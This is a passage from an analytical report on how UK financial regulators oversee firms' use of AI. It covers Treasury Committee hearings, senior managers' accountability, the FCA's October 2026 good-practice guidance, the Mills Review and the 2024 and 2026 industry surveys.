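Geale argued that these rules had already worked when a firm did not understand its own technology. The FCA had taken enforcement action against a firm in the market for high-cost short-term credit, which includes payday loans. The firm "did not adequately understand what was happening in the black box", and its customers had poor outcomes as a result. He said the FCA had the tools it needed in the senior managers regime, the Consumer Duty, the rules on systems and controls, and the threshold conditions, which are the minimum standards a firm must meet to remain authorised.

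Geale did not name the firm. It could have been Amigo Loans, which had automated much of its lending. The FCA publicly censured Amigo in February 2023 for failing to check properly whether borrowers and their guarantors could afford its loans. But Amigo's loans, though expensive, ran for up to five years and so were not short-term, and he may have meant another firm.

Grady replied that this was about algorithms, and asked whether the witnesses knew of any firm that a regulator had told to improve its management of AI. Geale said he was not aware of any such conversations. He said the FCA did talk to larger firms about the AI applications they were considering, and tried to find out, before they went ahead, whether they had controls in place.

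Glen asked about the Consumer Duty, particularly about firms that failed to make their decisions transparent and explicable. Geale was not aware of any concluded enforcement action on this. He objected to treating enforcement as the only measure of the FCA's work, and gave the example of savings accounts. The FCA had told firms they were not being clear enough with customers about their options. Significant numbers of people then moved out of instant-access accounts they did not need, and the gap between changes in the base rate and changes in savings rates narrowed. When Glen described this as nudging firms, Geale said that "nudge may even be a bit weak in some cases".

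The savings example shows that the Duty can change firms' behaviour without a fine. It is weaker evidence that the Duty can do the same for AI. Anyone can compare published savings rates with the base rate, but a supervisor has no published figure for how many people a bank's model has wrongly refused.

The lack of cases does not show that the rules are failing either. The Duty was little more than two years old at the time of the hearing, and FCA investigations often take longer. Mutton said that firms regarded roughly 70% of their uses of AI as low-impact, so there may have been few serious cases to find. But until a regulator brings a case, nobody knows how it would apply the "reasonable steps" test to a manager who had relied on an AI model, and lawyers can only extrapolate from cases like TSB's.

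It is not certain that the record was still empty in December 2026, but legal commentary at the time was largely about what firms should expect. In July 2025 Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services* (2025) predicted that any action would come from breaches of existing obligations, and listed failures of governance and oversight first. In October 2026 the law firm Latham & Watkins, in an article carried as LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), expected scrutiny of firms' use of AI to increase and advised firms to have evidence ready that they met the FCA's expectations. In November 2026 the FCA was still reminding firms using AI agents that the business and its senior managers keep their regulatory obligations, as Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported.

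### Answering for a model that nobody can explain

Innovate Finance, which represents financial technology companies, told the Committee that there was a conflict within the rules. Under the senior managers regime, managers are expected to show that they understand and control the risks in their part of the business. If nobody can explain why a model produces its results, it is hard to see how a manager could show this. A cautious manager might then refuse to use a model that would have served customers better, while a manager who used it would be taking a personal risk of unknown size.

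Geale answered that "'I did not understand it' is not a defence". He added that managers should understand what they are deploying, "or you should understand what you are seeking to achieve". These are very different requirements. The head of retail lending can easily understand what the bank wants from a credit model, and can measure whether the bank is getting it, without knowing how the model reaches a score. If that is enough, most of the conflict disappears, but if the FCA also expects managers to understand the model itself, Innovate Finance's concern is valid.

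The wording of the law favours the more lenient reading, since it requires reasonable steps and nobody can reasonably be expected to do the impossible. But a manager deciding whether to approve a model would want the regulator to confirm that beforehand, which is one reason firms asked for guidance. The guidance came in October 2026, but David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought it "shines little light on regulatory expectations", according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

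Hall accepted that no one fully understands these models. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used. Hall did not find this alarming in itself, because he thought the understanding required should rise with the risk. He said a firm that cannot fully understand a model can put limits on it, test it for unexpected behaviour, compare it with a simpler version, work out which inputs drive its results, and install a kill switch.

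One common way to work out which inputs matter is to calculate Shapley values, which Hall mentioned later in the hearing. They give each input a share of the difference between one person's score and the average score. Suppose the average score in the loan example is 70 and the refused applicant scored 40, because her file showed missed payments and heavy use of credit cards. The missed payments alone would have reduced the score to 50, and the card use alone to 65. Counting the missed payments first attributes 20 points to them and the other 10 to the card use. Counting the card use first attributes 5 points to it and 25 to the missed payments. Each input's Shapley value is the average of its points in the two orders, which is 22.5 for the missed payments and 7.5 for the card use.

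With that result, the bank could tell the applicant that missed payments were the main reason for its decision, and she could reply that she had never missed one. The method would not have revealed that the record was false, because it shows how the model used its data, and the model was working as intended. Rusu's account of how the FCA might assess explainability has the same limitation. She said that a lender should record which variables best predicted its decisions and check that those decisions matched what it expected of customers. A lender could do both without discovering that the missed payments on an applicant's file were somebody else's.

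Chris Coghlan, a Liberal Democrat MP, said that in 2007 he had audited an investment bank's models for collateralised debt obligations, which bundled together large numbers of loans. He had not understood the models, and was fairly sure that nobody in the bank had either, except possibly the mathematicians who built them. Hall replied that those models had relied on one assumption, that borrowers in different places would not all default together, and that some institutions did not realise how much depended on it. An AI model may similarly contain a parameter that matters enormously in a crisis but hardly at all in normal times, so an explanation based on recent data could miss it.

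Mutton thought one of the hardest things was knowing when a model had changed. He pointed to work in the AI industry on documenting how developers train their models, what they intend them for and when they will change them. A bank that buys its model depends on the developer for this information, and the financial regulators cannot normally require the developer to provide it.

Hall's principle is sensible, but it leaves open whose risk should count. A mistake over one £8,000 loan is trivial for a large bank but may be serious for the applicant. If a firm measures risk by the effect on its own balance sheet, as SS1/23 encourages, it may decide it needs only a modest understanding of decisions that matter a great deal to customers. The Consumer Duty ought to correct for this because it concerns harm to customers, but it does not specify how well a firm must be able to explain an individual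 refusal.

### A senior manager for AI

Responsibility for a model may be split between the heads of lending, operations and risk, and one solution would be to put a single person in charge of AI. According to Foot Anstey's *What FCA wants to see from advisers using AI*, the FCA had consulted on whether to make firms assign responsibility for AI to a particular senior manager or add it to existing senior managers' responsibilities, or to give firms guidance on what reasonable steps would mean.

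When Grady asked Geale about a new senior management function for AI, Geale was "not sure" it was needed, because the existing framework would cover it. When Glen asked Rigby the same question at the Treasury Committee's hearing in November 2025, she said the role was "not necessary", since senior managers were already responsible for outcomes in their areas. She added that many financial firms had one person responsible for AI, and that nothing in the regulation prevented adding new categories.

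There is a good argument for this position that neither of them made. If a bank had a senior manager for AI, the head of retail lending, who decides whom the bank should lend to, could blame that person for a bad credit model. Whoever runs the business should stay responsible for the outcome.

However, the regime is not as neutral about technology as the authorities' general argument suggests. SS1/23 already expects the banks it covers to make one senior manager accountable for managing model risk overall. Below senior level, the FCA's rules single out staff who approve or monitor trading algorithms, and firms must certify each year that these people are fit for the job. Regulators have therefore been willing to create specific roles where they thought a technology was risky enough. The case for doing so with AI is strongest at firms outside SS1/23, which may have nobody with an overview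 of their models.

Rigby told MPs that the Government wanted to cut the burden of the senior managers regime by 50%, as part of a wider effort to reduce the cost of regulation by a quarter. In July 2025 the Treasury had consulted on taking the certification of less senior staff out of legislation, so that the regulators could replace it with something simpler, and on requiring advance approval for fewer senior appointments.

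Neither change would alter the duty to take reasonable steps, so the cut does not directly contradict the authorities' reliance on the regime. Fewer forms for routine appointments would make little difference to how the regime applies to AI, but without clear records of who is responsible for what, the FCA would struggle to establish which manager should have questioned the credit model.

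## The call for practical guidance and the FCA's answer

Suppose the head of retail lending at the invented bank had wanted to do everything properly before approving the credit model. The law required reasonable steps, but when the Treasury Committee reported in January 2026, the regulators had not pointed to any case showing what steps were reasonable for an AI model bought from an outside developer. The manager would have had to guess whether the developer's own test results were enough or whether staff should also re-examine some of the refusals, and if so, how many.

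The Committee wanted the FCA to settle such questions through guidance, and did not ask for new rules. This matched firms' complaints. In LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that firms had welcomed the FCA's long-standing refusal to introduce AI-specific regulation, but struggled to understand how the existing framework should apply to AI "in new and untested scenarios". Guidance was also hard for the authorities to oppose, because it leaves technology-neutral rules unchanged.

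FCA guidance does not bind firms, which can comply with a rule in other ways, but it does carry some legal weight. Under its penalty policy, the FCA will not take action against a person for behaviour that it considers to be in line with its guidance or other material it has published in support of its rules. Managers worried about personal liability may value this protection more than the advice itself.

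### What firms could not work out

The Committee had evidence that firms were working out for themselves how the rulebook applied to AI. It came from the financial regulation lawyer Omar Salem, the law firm Burges Salmon, the Association of British Insurers and the technology trade body techUK. All of them have an interest in the matter, but firms and their advisers do not often ask a regulator to publish more guidance. Respondents to the 2022 discussion paper had already made the same request, and Rigby had acknowledged it in November 2025.

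The FCA accepted that worry about accountability could "lead to reluctance" to use AI. If AI helps some borrowers, as Rusu had told MPs, clearer guidance would support both growth and consumer protection.

Consumer protection was the first subject that the MPs wanted the guidance to cover. They had heard a good deal about the lack of transparency when AI decides who gets credit or insurance, according to Regulation Tomorrow's (2026) summary of their report. A lender might reasonably ask how detailed an explanation it must give someone it refuses, or how large a difference in refusal rates between two groups should prompt an investigation.

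On accountability, the Committee asked what "level of assurance" the FCA expected of senior managers, which in practice means how much evidence they need that a model is safe to use. This is the harder of the two subjects, because if the regulator sets a precise level, it will soon be wrong for some firm or model, and if it leaves the level vague, managers learn little more than that they should be reasonable.

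### The reply of April 2026

The Treasury Committee published the FCA's reply on 16 April. According to *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* (Wiles, 2026), the FCA restated that its rules on conduct, governance, systems and controls, and consumer protection already covered AI, and pointed to its work with firms through supervision, sandboxes and live testing. Regulation Tomorrow reported that the FCA also cited its 2024 AI Update as setting out how the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime apply to AI, and mentioned the Mills Review, which would add to its evidence.

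In its AI Update of April 2024, the FCA took the government's five principles for regulators dealing with AI, such as fairness and accountability, and listed the existing rules that served each one. The list is useful for finding the relevant rule but less useful for deciding what to do next, as the update's treatment of explainability shows. Bird & Bird's *The FCA publishes its expectations of UK financial services firms* notes that the FCA's framework did not specifically address the transparency or explainability of AI systems. The FCA instead referred firms to its general approach to consumer protection, including the duty to act in good faith, which involves honesty and fair and open dealing.

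A lender could agree with all of that and still not know whether "your credit file was the main reason" is an adequate explanation. The FCA also warned that bias in AI risk assessments might shut some customers out of a market. It reminded firms of their obligations under data protection and equality law but, again, did not specify what test they should run.

The Update was 21 months old when the Committee made its recommendation, so the MPs were asking for something beyond it.

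The FCA partly accepted the recommendation. It resisted the form that the MPs had proposed, saying in its reply that it had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance", but it promised firms further help after the Committee's report. Addleshaw Goddard called this a commitment to "best- and poor-practice guidance, rather than new rules". The difference is partly procedural, because the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 normally requires the FCA to consult the public before it issues general guidance on its rules, whereas it can publish examples of what it has seen firms do well or badly without consulting.

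In a June post quoted by FOW (2026), Henrike Mueller, who manages the FCA's AI strategy team, wrote that the publication would come "later in the year". This was less specific than the Committee's deadline of the end of 2026 but compatible with it. Mueller added that the publication had to "answer the most urgent questions". The FCA was then discussing with firms how they oversaw AI systems, monitored outcomes, explained decisions and treated vulnerable customers fairly. Firms had said they were unsure about much the same topics.

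The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the FCA's response "incremental". It also reported that market participants could suggest examples of good and poor practice to the FCA through an online survey called the AI Input Zone. This kept the examples realistic, but it also meant they would partly reflect what the industry already thought was good.

### The Mills Review

The FCA opened the Mills Review to comments on 26 January 2026, six days after the Committee published its report. The FCA had almost certainly planned the review before it saw the recommendation, so the review is better understood as a separate project than as an answer to the MPs.

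Its remit was also different, since the FCA's board wanted it to look ahead to 2030 and beyond. In the engagement paper, Mills asked respondents about the effects on consumers and how regulators might need to change, and gave them until 24 February to reply. The team also commissioned a survey of more than 5,000 consumers, ran focus groups and compared approaches in other countries.

Mills expected a shift from services run by people to services that AI provides continuously and on a customer's behalf. An AI system might recommend a savings account, open it and move the money, within limits the customer had agreed. Mills thought this could help, for example, people who never switch to a better product or cannot afford advice, but could also increase fraud, cyber risk and harm to consumers. About one in five UK adults were already open to AI making decisions for them, according to the FCA's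 *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026).

The review ended with seven recommendations to the FCA's board. Mills wanted the FCA to:

- secure and adapt its regulatory perimeter;
- strengthen coordination and oversight across the system;
- monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt its frameworks;
- expand its AI Lab, which runs its testing services for firms;
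- enable the foundations for "agentic finance", in which AI agents act for customers;
- use AI agents in its own supervision;
- develop a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money.

None of these recommendations is guidance on how a firm should apply the Consumer Duty to a model it already uses. The recommendation on autonomous models comes nearest, because adapting the frameworks would mean deciding who is accountable for an AI agent's mistakes. But a lender with an ordinary credit model would find little help in the list. The review did seriously address the MPs' wider complaint that the authorities were not looking far enough ahead.

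### The hearing of 15 July 2026

The FCA's leaders appeared before the Treasury Committee nine days after the review came out. Nikhil Rathi, the chief executive, drew the same distinction between the review and the FCA's current work. "We are doing so much work on today," he said, and explained that the review's purpose was to ask about the future.

MPs did not ask what had become of their first recommendation, though this was a natural moment to do so. Hillier asked whether the FCA could keep up with the pace of AI, whether it could compete with technology companies for staff and how its own use of AI agents was going. She remarked that the Committee could have spent a whole session on the Mills Review. No one mentioned the guidance or the end-of-year deadline, even though the FCA had already announced a publication that its witnesses could have described.

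Sarah Pritchard, the deputy chief executive, came closest to addressing the subject in an answer about resources. She said the FCA was looking at how to give firms more of a "feedback loop" on good practice, problems with explainability and possible bias in outcomes, because these came up in many of its discussions with firms. She did not say how far the FCA would go in telling managers what was expected of them.

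Pritchard later gave an example that firms could learn from. One firm noticed that its systems were automatically refusing credit to customers with additional mobility needs much more often than it had expected. It found an automatic rule that led to refusals for people who declared benefits as their main source of income, and corrected the problem. Pritchard was talking about vulnerable customers and did not say that the system used AI, but the same check would work on an AI model.

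A manager can learn from an example like this to compare refusal rates for different groups, and to check whether a rule that looks harmless is causing any unexpected gap. The example does not cover how large a gap should cause concern, how often to check, or what to do if the gap has no obvious cause.

Two other exchanges at the hearing touched on the same dispute, though neither was about AI. In one, Glen argued that if the FCA left its rules on investment platforms' fees ambiguous, each platform would present its charges slightly differently and customers could not compare them. Pritchard replied that the FCA had to balance how much it prescribed against how much it left to the Consumer Duty, so that firms could innovate and the rules would not need constant updating. An insurer explaining an AI pricing decision is in much the same position as these platforms.

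Rathi was worried about a bill then before Parliament that would oblige the Financial Ombudsman Service to refer ambiguous rules to the FCA, which would have to reply within 30 days. He feared that parties to a dispute would exploit this and clog up the system. If the bill passed in that form, unclear rules would burden the FCA as well as firms. A customer complaining about a decision made by AI could easily raise a point that the FCA had never addressed. Guidance that settled the more common questions in advance would save the FCA some of this work.

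### The examples of October 2026

On 19 October the FCA published the promised material as a web page, *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*. It took the examples from its supervision, engagement with industry and AI Lab. Rusu gave a speech the same day at a Bloomberg event, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*. Latham & Watkins read the speech as confirmation that the FCA was building the Mills Review's recommendations into its current work.

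The FCA published its guidance ten weeks before the Committee's deadline. Latham & Watkins listed its three main areas as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The first two correspond to the subjects on which the MPs had asked for guidance. The third goes beyond their request and includes a warning about "overreliance" on AI providers, which O'Hanlon (2026) reported in *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers*. That warning is directly relevant to the bank in the example.

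Some in the industry took it as a call for caution. In Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone said insurers would have to distinguish between uses of AI and set controls for each, which he thought especially important where AI informs decisions with serious financial consequences for customers. Hall had made the same point to MPs a year earlier.

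The page was practical and on time. It is less clear that it was "comprehensive", as the Committee had asked, especially on senior managers. The lawyer David Rundle thought the page explained little about what the regulator expected, a criticism he made in an Investment Week article about a gap in senior management accountability.

The format of the examples may be part of the reason. Examples of good practice show what a well-run firm did, which may be more than the law requires, while examples of poor practice show what fell short. The standard a manager must meet to escape liability lies somewhere between the two, and the examples may not show where. Most examples are also about firms, whereas the legal test for a senior manager is about that person's conduct. To answer the Committee fully, the FCA would need to take a situation such as the purchase of a credit model and state what it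 would expect the responsible manager to have asked for, seen and recorded before approving it.

The FCA has some reason not to write a detailed standard, because with so few enforcement cases to draw on, it could easily make one too strict or too lax. But managers needed help because there were so few cases, and if the FCA waits for enforcement to settle the standard, the first few managers it investigates will have to learn what the standard is from their own investigations.

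### AI agents and automated decisions

The October page was one of several AI publications the FCA issued that autumn, and it was careful about their status. On 2 September it had published observations on how the most advanced AI models might affect firms' cybersecurity, based on a review of what firms had told it. One was that a model's usefulness and safety depend heavily on the controls and processes around it. Regulation Tomorrow noted that the FCA was introducing no new rules, guidance or regulatory expectations. Firms could learn from the observations, but they did not answer the Committee's request.

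On 24 November the FCA went further in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), setting out expectations for those developing and deploying AI agents in financial services. According to O'Hanlon's *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (2026), firms had to communicate transparently with customers. Stating expectations commits a regulator more than describing examples does, so in form this was closer to what the MPs had wanted. But it covered only AI agents, which fewer firms were using than ordinary predictive models.

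The FCA addressed these expectations to technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Many of those providers and platforms do not need FCA authorisation, so the regulator will need new powers or help from other regulators to do much more than state its expectations.

The FCA also planned a code of practice on automated decisions with the Information Commissioner's Office. In the 2024 Update, the FCA had mostly just reminded firms that data protection law also applied. A code agreed by both regulators could help in a case like the refused loan, where the bank has to satisfy both, by sparing firms the kind of conflicting demands that Lawrence had described to the Committee.

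None of the FCA's AI publications between September and November was this code. Even when complete, the code would mainly address the consumer half of the Committee's request. Data protection law places its duties on organisations, so a code based on it would be an odd place to explain how much assurance a senior manager needs before approving a model.

### Guidance that firms treat as rules

Not everyone in the industry supported the Committee's call for practical guidance. TheCityUK, which represents financial and related professional services, consulted its members for its response to the Mills Review. They generally wanted clarity on how existing rules applied to particular uses of AI, above all where a firm depended on a long chain of suppliers that the FCA did not regulate. They disagreed about how to provide it. Some saw value in non-binding examples based on realistic scenarios. Others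 said any clarification should address a clearly defined problem for which there was evidence, and "must not harden into de facto prescriptive rules".

The law firm Linklaters made a similar objection to the Committee's proposal. It said that the Consumer Duty and the senior managers regime already came with extensive rules and guidance, and that firms "would effectively have to treat any new AI-specific guidelines as rules". On this view, compliance departments would turn the FCA's examples into a checklist even if the FCA called them non-binding. A small lender might then copy a large bank's controls because the FCA had praised them, and spend more than the risk justified.

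Events after 19 October suggest that the worry was reasonable. Within two weeks Latham & Watkins was advising firms to map their uses of AI against the good and poor practices. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported lawyers' warnings that tougher supervision and enforcement would follow, after the FCA had detected failings at more than 200 companies. The FCA used a milder phrase, "areas for improvement", and law firms benefit when clients worry about enforcement. But Pritchard had told MPs in July that the FCA had 11 active enforcement cases under the Consumer Duty, six of them in insurance. She did not say that any involved AI. Still, a firm that knew of those cases would be unwise to ignore the practices the FCA had just described as poor.

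The objection is weaker than it looks as an argument against having any guidance. If firms could safely ignore what the FCA publishes, they could not safely rely on it either, and managers would be no better off. The influence that Linklaters complained of would also let the head of retail lending approve a model with some confidence. The better response to the critics is for the FCA to write examples for small firms as well as large ones, and to say plainly when a good practice exceeds the minimum. TheCityUK suggested that the FCA and industry should first agree which uses of AI most needed explaining. The FCA had gone some way towards that with its survey, although consumer groups would have as strong a claim as firms to help choose those uses.

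## Monitoring firms' use of AI and the charge of "wait and see"

The FCA needed to know what firms were doing with AI to choose useful examples for its October 2026 guidance. The regulators' wider defence also depends on this knowledge, because if they don't write rules in advance, they have to notice growing risks early. The authorities told the Treasury Committee that they would. They survey firms, talk to the largest ones, follow complaints, meet outside experts and watch some firms test new products. The Committee complained that they did too little beyond this monitoring.

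### The 2024 survey

The Bank and the FCA surveyed firms about machine learning in 2019 and 2022, and about AI more broadly in 2024 and 2026. At the October 2025 hearing, the witnesses relied on the third survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which was then eleven months old. The survey received 118 responses, including 50 from UK banks, 19 from insurers and 18 from international banks. The regulators published only anonymised, combined results.

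Firms rated the "materiality", or impact, of each use of AI as low, medium or high. They could consider the money involved, the number of customers affected, how much the business relied on the model, and the possible effect on the firm's solvency and financial performance. Firms rated 62% of uses as low, 22% as medium and 16% as high.

Mutton told MPs that roughly 70% of AI uses were low-impact. That is close to the 71% that firms reported for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, but those made up only 17% of all uses. Rusu then repeated Mutton's number as the share of applications that were "internal, back office", but internal applications are not necessarily low-impact. A model that looks for money laundering works out of customers' sight, yet it can lead a bank to freeze somebody's account.

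The difference between 62% and 70% matters mainly because the authorities relied on the figure. When Hillier asked Rigby in November 2025 what protected the public from bad data in a model, Rigby mentioned the PRA's guidance on models, then said the risk was "being minimised by virtue of AI being used for lower-materiality decisions". She was describing what firms had chosen to do by 2024. No rule confined AI to low-impact work, and Mutton thought it would be appropriate for firms to move into more material uses if the regulation and their understanding were good enough.

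The share of high-impact uses was not negligible either. The median large international bank reported 49 uses of AI. If 16% of those were highly material, the bank had about eight whose failure could seriously damage it.

The ratings also suit the PRA's purposes better than the FCA's, because a small lending model with little impact on the bank can still matter a great deal to people denied loans because of it.

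The survey was also a rare measure of the demand for guidance. It found that 13% of firms saw a lack of clarity in the Consumer Duty as a constraint on their use of AI, while 23% complained of the burden it imposed. This suggests that the lack of clarity troubled only a minority of firms in 2024, though it does not refute the lawyers and trade bodies who asked the FCA to be more specific.

### How well firms understood their models

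Mutton cited one figure from the survey in two contradictory ways. Early in the hearing, he said that only 34% of management felt they fully grasped the complexities of their models. Later, when Grady asked whether regulated institutions had people who understood AI well enough, he said that 34% of institutions "don't have a full understanding".

The first version was nearly correct. Among firms that were using AI or planned to within three years, 34% said they had a "complete understanding" of the AI technologies they used, and 46% said they had only a "partial understanding". Respondents were describing their firms, not individual managers. At least 46% of the firms therefore lacked a complete understanding, and the share could have been as high as 66%, depending on how the remaining fifth answered.

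Mutton was probably misremembering, since he had given the less flattering version about half an hour earlier. But he made the mistake when answering the question where the number mattered most, and it made the industry look much better informed than it had said it was.

The Bank and the FCA attributed firms' partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies, which firms understood less well than their own. About 81% of firms using AI applied some method of explaining its results, and over half used three or more. Such methods have limits, as the credit example showed, so a firm that uses several may still be right to call its understanding partial.

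### The 2026 survey

The regulators ran their fourth survey in July 2026. *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (Berchem, 2026) reported that they encouraged all firms to complete it. The results came out on 26 October as the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026).

This time 196 firms responded, and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The share using AI was 86%, compared with 75% in 2024. The regulators warned against comparing the two figures directly because the respondents and the scope of the survey had changed. An open invitation also tends to attract firms interested in the subject. The 196 are fewer than one in 250 of the firms the FCA regulates, but a sample that includes the biggest banks covers a much larger share of the financial system.

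Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The published results of the 2024 survey contained no figures on agents.

Firms mostly limited how far AI agents could act on their own. DIGIT reported that 80% of respondents used agents to support people's decisions, 46% had agents that could act within predefined rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2% had agents that could start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive work such as executing trades, making payments or approving outcomes for customers.

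These figures support what Geale and Mutton had said about firms being cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater did not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of a *Financial Times* story. Still, 2% of 105 firms is about two firms. How reassuring that is depends on whether they are small brokers or large trading houses, which the public cannot learn from an anonymised survey.

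Firms' answers about how well they understood their AI were less reassuring. Only 24% said they had an in-depth understanding of the AI systems they got from third parties, and 81% relied mainly on suppliers' assurances. The 24% is not comparable with the 34% from 2024, which covered all of a firm's AI. Third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms rated as highly material, so the gap in understanding affected some of their most important models. The PRA had fined TSB's former chief information officer for a similar reliance on a supplier's assurances.

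Firms' own checks were also patchy. In the full survey, 94% of respondents had firm-wide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported monitoring their systems continuously, and around half reported reviewing them periodically. Some of the others may have used AI only for trivial tasks. Even so, Geale had told MPs that the FCA expected firms to test outcomes and correct them, which is hard to do without monitoring the model.

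### Supervisors, complaints and the AI Consortium

The authorities did not claim that a survey every two years was enough to keep them up to date. Mutton said the Bank had frequent contact with the systemic institutions it supervises and could ask them what they were doing. It also spoke to technology suppliers. As Geale had explained, the FCA questioned larger firms about their plans for AI.

In 2026 the PRA listed AI among its supervisory priorities. Breeden told the Committee that this would make AI "a key topic of exploration and scrutiny" in conversations with firms. The Bank also holds occasional rounds of meetings with market participants, partly to hear from firms that it does not regulate. These meetings are useful because a hedge fund that the PRA does not supervise can start a market fall that hurts banks.

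The government also wanted to know about the regulators' work, for somewhat different reasons. On 28 January 2026, eight days after the Committee published its report, ministers asked the regulators for a plan to enable safe innovation with AI. According to A&O Shearman's *BoE and PRA Response On AI In Financial Services* (2026), they also asked for annual reports on how supervision and regulation supported AI-driven innovation and growth. These reports could also cover the harms supervisors had found and how they had responded.

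For the tens of thousands of firms that do not speak regularly with a supervisor, the FCA depends more on signs of trouble. Rusu said that it monitored complaints, social media and its supervision hub, the contact centre that takes queries from firms and the public. Geale added that it also drew on the ombudsman's experience and on trends in which products were selling. These sources reveal obvious failures quickly. If a bank's chatbot starts giving absurd answers, for example, customers will post them online the same day. But the sources are poor at detecting harms that people do not recognise, such as a wrongly refused loan, and they reveal a problem only after it has affected at least one customer.

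The AI Consortium was meant to look further ahead. The Bank and the FCA set it up in May 2025 to hear from people in industry and elsewhere about how AI was developing in UK finance. Breeden listed four strands of work:

- concentration risks, including those from outside suppliers of models;
- "edge cases", as firms move AI into areas that matter more for financial stability, such as credit risk assessment and trading;
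- explainability and transparency in generative AI;
- the ways AI could speed up contagion in financial markets.

The work on edge cases matters to Rigby's argument because, if low-impact use keeps the risk down, the authorities need to know when firms start to move beyond it. Breeden said that the Consortium would publish a report during 2026. The Consortium has no power over firms, however, so its findings can protect customers or markets only if a regulator or a firm acts on them.

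### The Supercharged Sandbox and AI Live Testing

Rusu's main evidence that the FCA was being proactive was its two testing services, which opened to applications in the summer of 2025 and take firms at different stages. The Supercharged Sandbox is for firms with an idea or an early version of a product. The FCA gives them synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, such as examples of typical frauds, and access to AI software from Nvidia, the American chip company. A small firm can then build and test a fraud detector without millions of real transactions of its own.

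AI Live Testing is for firms that have already developed a system and are closer to using it. The first group, which the FCA announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander.

Hillier asked Rusu to explain in simple English what happened when a firm came in. Rusu described a firm that had an ordinary chatbot, where customers typed in questions, and wanted to make it conversational. During testing, the firm would have to limit what the chatbot could answer. For example, if a customer asked about a personal situation, it should say that it could not give advice on that. This is a real safeguard because an unlimited chatbot might stray into regulated financial advice, and the firm would put it in place before the public used the product.

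The FCA follows firms' work from selecting the data to using the finished system. Rusu said this gave it "line of sight to where the risks are". Hillier asked whether firms would have any problem sharing all of this, since their models are often commercially sensitive, and Rusu said they should not. Geale confirmed that firms in the sandbox received more scrutiny than they would in day-to-day supervision.

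Other firms learn about the tests afterwards. Rusu said that the FCA published the results of its development sprints and planned showcase events to explain what firms had tested, how it worked and the outcome. Some of the lessons went into the good and poor practice that the FCA published in October 2026. On 18 November, the FCA (2026) announced a platform that collects real examples of AI adoption across financial services. It was intended to help firms "identify emerging trends and opportunities", so it seems to be more for sharing ideas than for recording mistakes.

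The FCA can learn only a limited amount about the whole market this way, because its innovation services take few firms. Rusu said she had kept their acceptance rate at about 30% for four years. At that rate, the roughly 180 applications she had reported by October 2025 would have produced about 55 places across the two services. She had doubled the number of firms the services could take and, over four years, had doubled the size of her team.

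Bobby Dean, a Liberal Democrat MP, had heard from financial technology companies that it used to be easier to get in, and asked whether more money would let the FCA accept more of them. Rusu said "Not necessarily", because the FCA selected for quality. An application had to be good, matter to the market and address financial crime, consumer issues or market outcomes.

This approach suits an innovation service, but it is a poor way to find out what is going wrong. The firms that get in have volunteered, prepared a strong application and chosen a product with a clear public benefit. A lender that has quietly installed a carelessly built credit model is unlikely to apply, and would probably be rejected if it did. Glen also raised the problem that a sophisticated model may start in the sandbox and then move on. The firm may change the model after the FCA has seen it tested, and customers may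 then deal with the changed version.

Banks and insurers at the Bank's roundtables in late 2025 saw no immediate need for the PRA to have its own sandbox and preferred the FCA's services, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). Duplicating the service would probably be wasteful. But the FCA's selection criteria favour benefits to customers and markets, so it is less likely to test the models that matter most for a bank's solvency, such as those used to decide how much money to set aside for bad loans.

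### What supervisors need to know

All of these methods depend on people who can recognise problems. Hillier asked the witnesses several times whether the regulators had enough such people, and Glen doubted whether the FCA could keep up with the most advanced firms. He suggested that it needed specialists who could question those firms proactively, instead of relying on an "older model" of regulation.

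Rusu said all FCA staff had received some AI education. Geale agreed that supervisors had to be able to question what they saw, though not the code itself.

Mutton, who gave the fuller answer, said that when he joined the Bank as a supervisor, his colleagues were mostly experts in credit and market risk or former traders. Knowledge of technology and operational risk had since become a much bigger part of the job. He did not think it realistic, or even appropriate, to train every supervisor to interrogate an AI model. The Bank needed enough expertise to have "a proper conversation" with a firm about its framework and its critical choices about modelling and data. He also thought the Bank gained practical knowledge from its own use of AI. By April 2026 the PRA was exploring whether large language models could help supervisors extract data and search it by asking questions in ordinary English.

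The division of labour makes sense. A supervisor does not need to write code to ask why the bank in the loan example trusted its data supplier, and that question would expose the fault sooner than inspecting the model would. But if the bank confidently gives a wrong answer, someone has to know enough to doubt it.

Coghlan recalled that in 2007 people at the investment bank he audited felt contempt for regulators, who in their view "aren't paid enough to understand what we are doing". Giving all staff a little training does not fix that. A group of specialists whom supervisors could send into a firm would help, but neither Rusu nor Mutton gave the Committee a number for such specialists when describing their organisations' skills. General AI training is easy to report because it reaches everyone, but it is little evidence of whether the regulator could win an argument with a bank's best modellers.

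### Who said the regulators were waiting

The Committee based its "wait-and-see" charge partly on the witnesses' own words, and it did not always use them fairly. Its report presented Mutton as saying that supervision "instead" had to be about dealing with impacts when they occur. This wording implies that the Bank had given up on preventing them.

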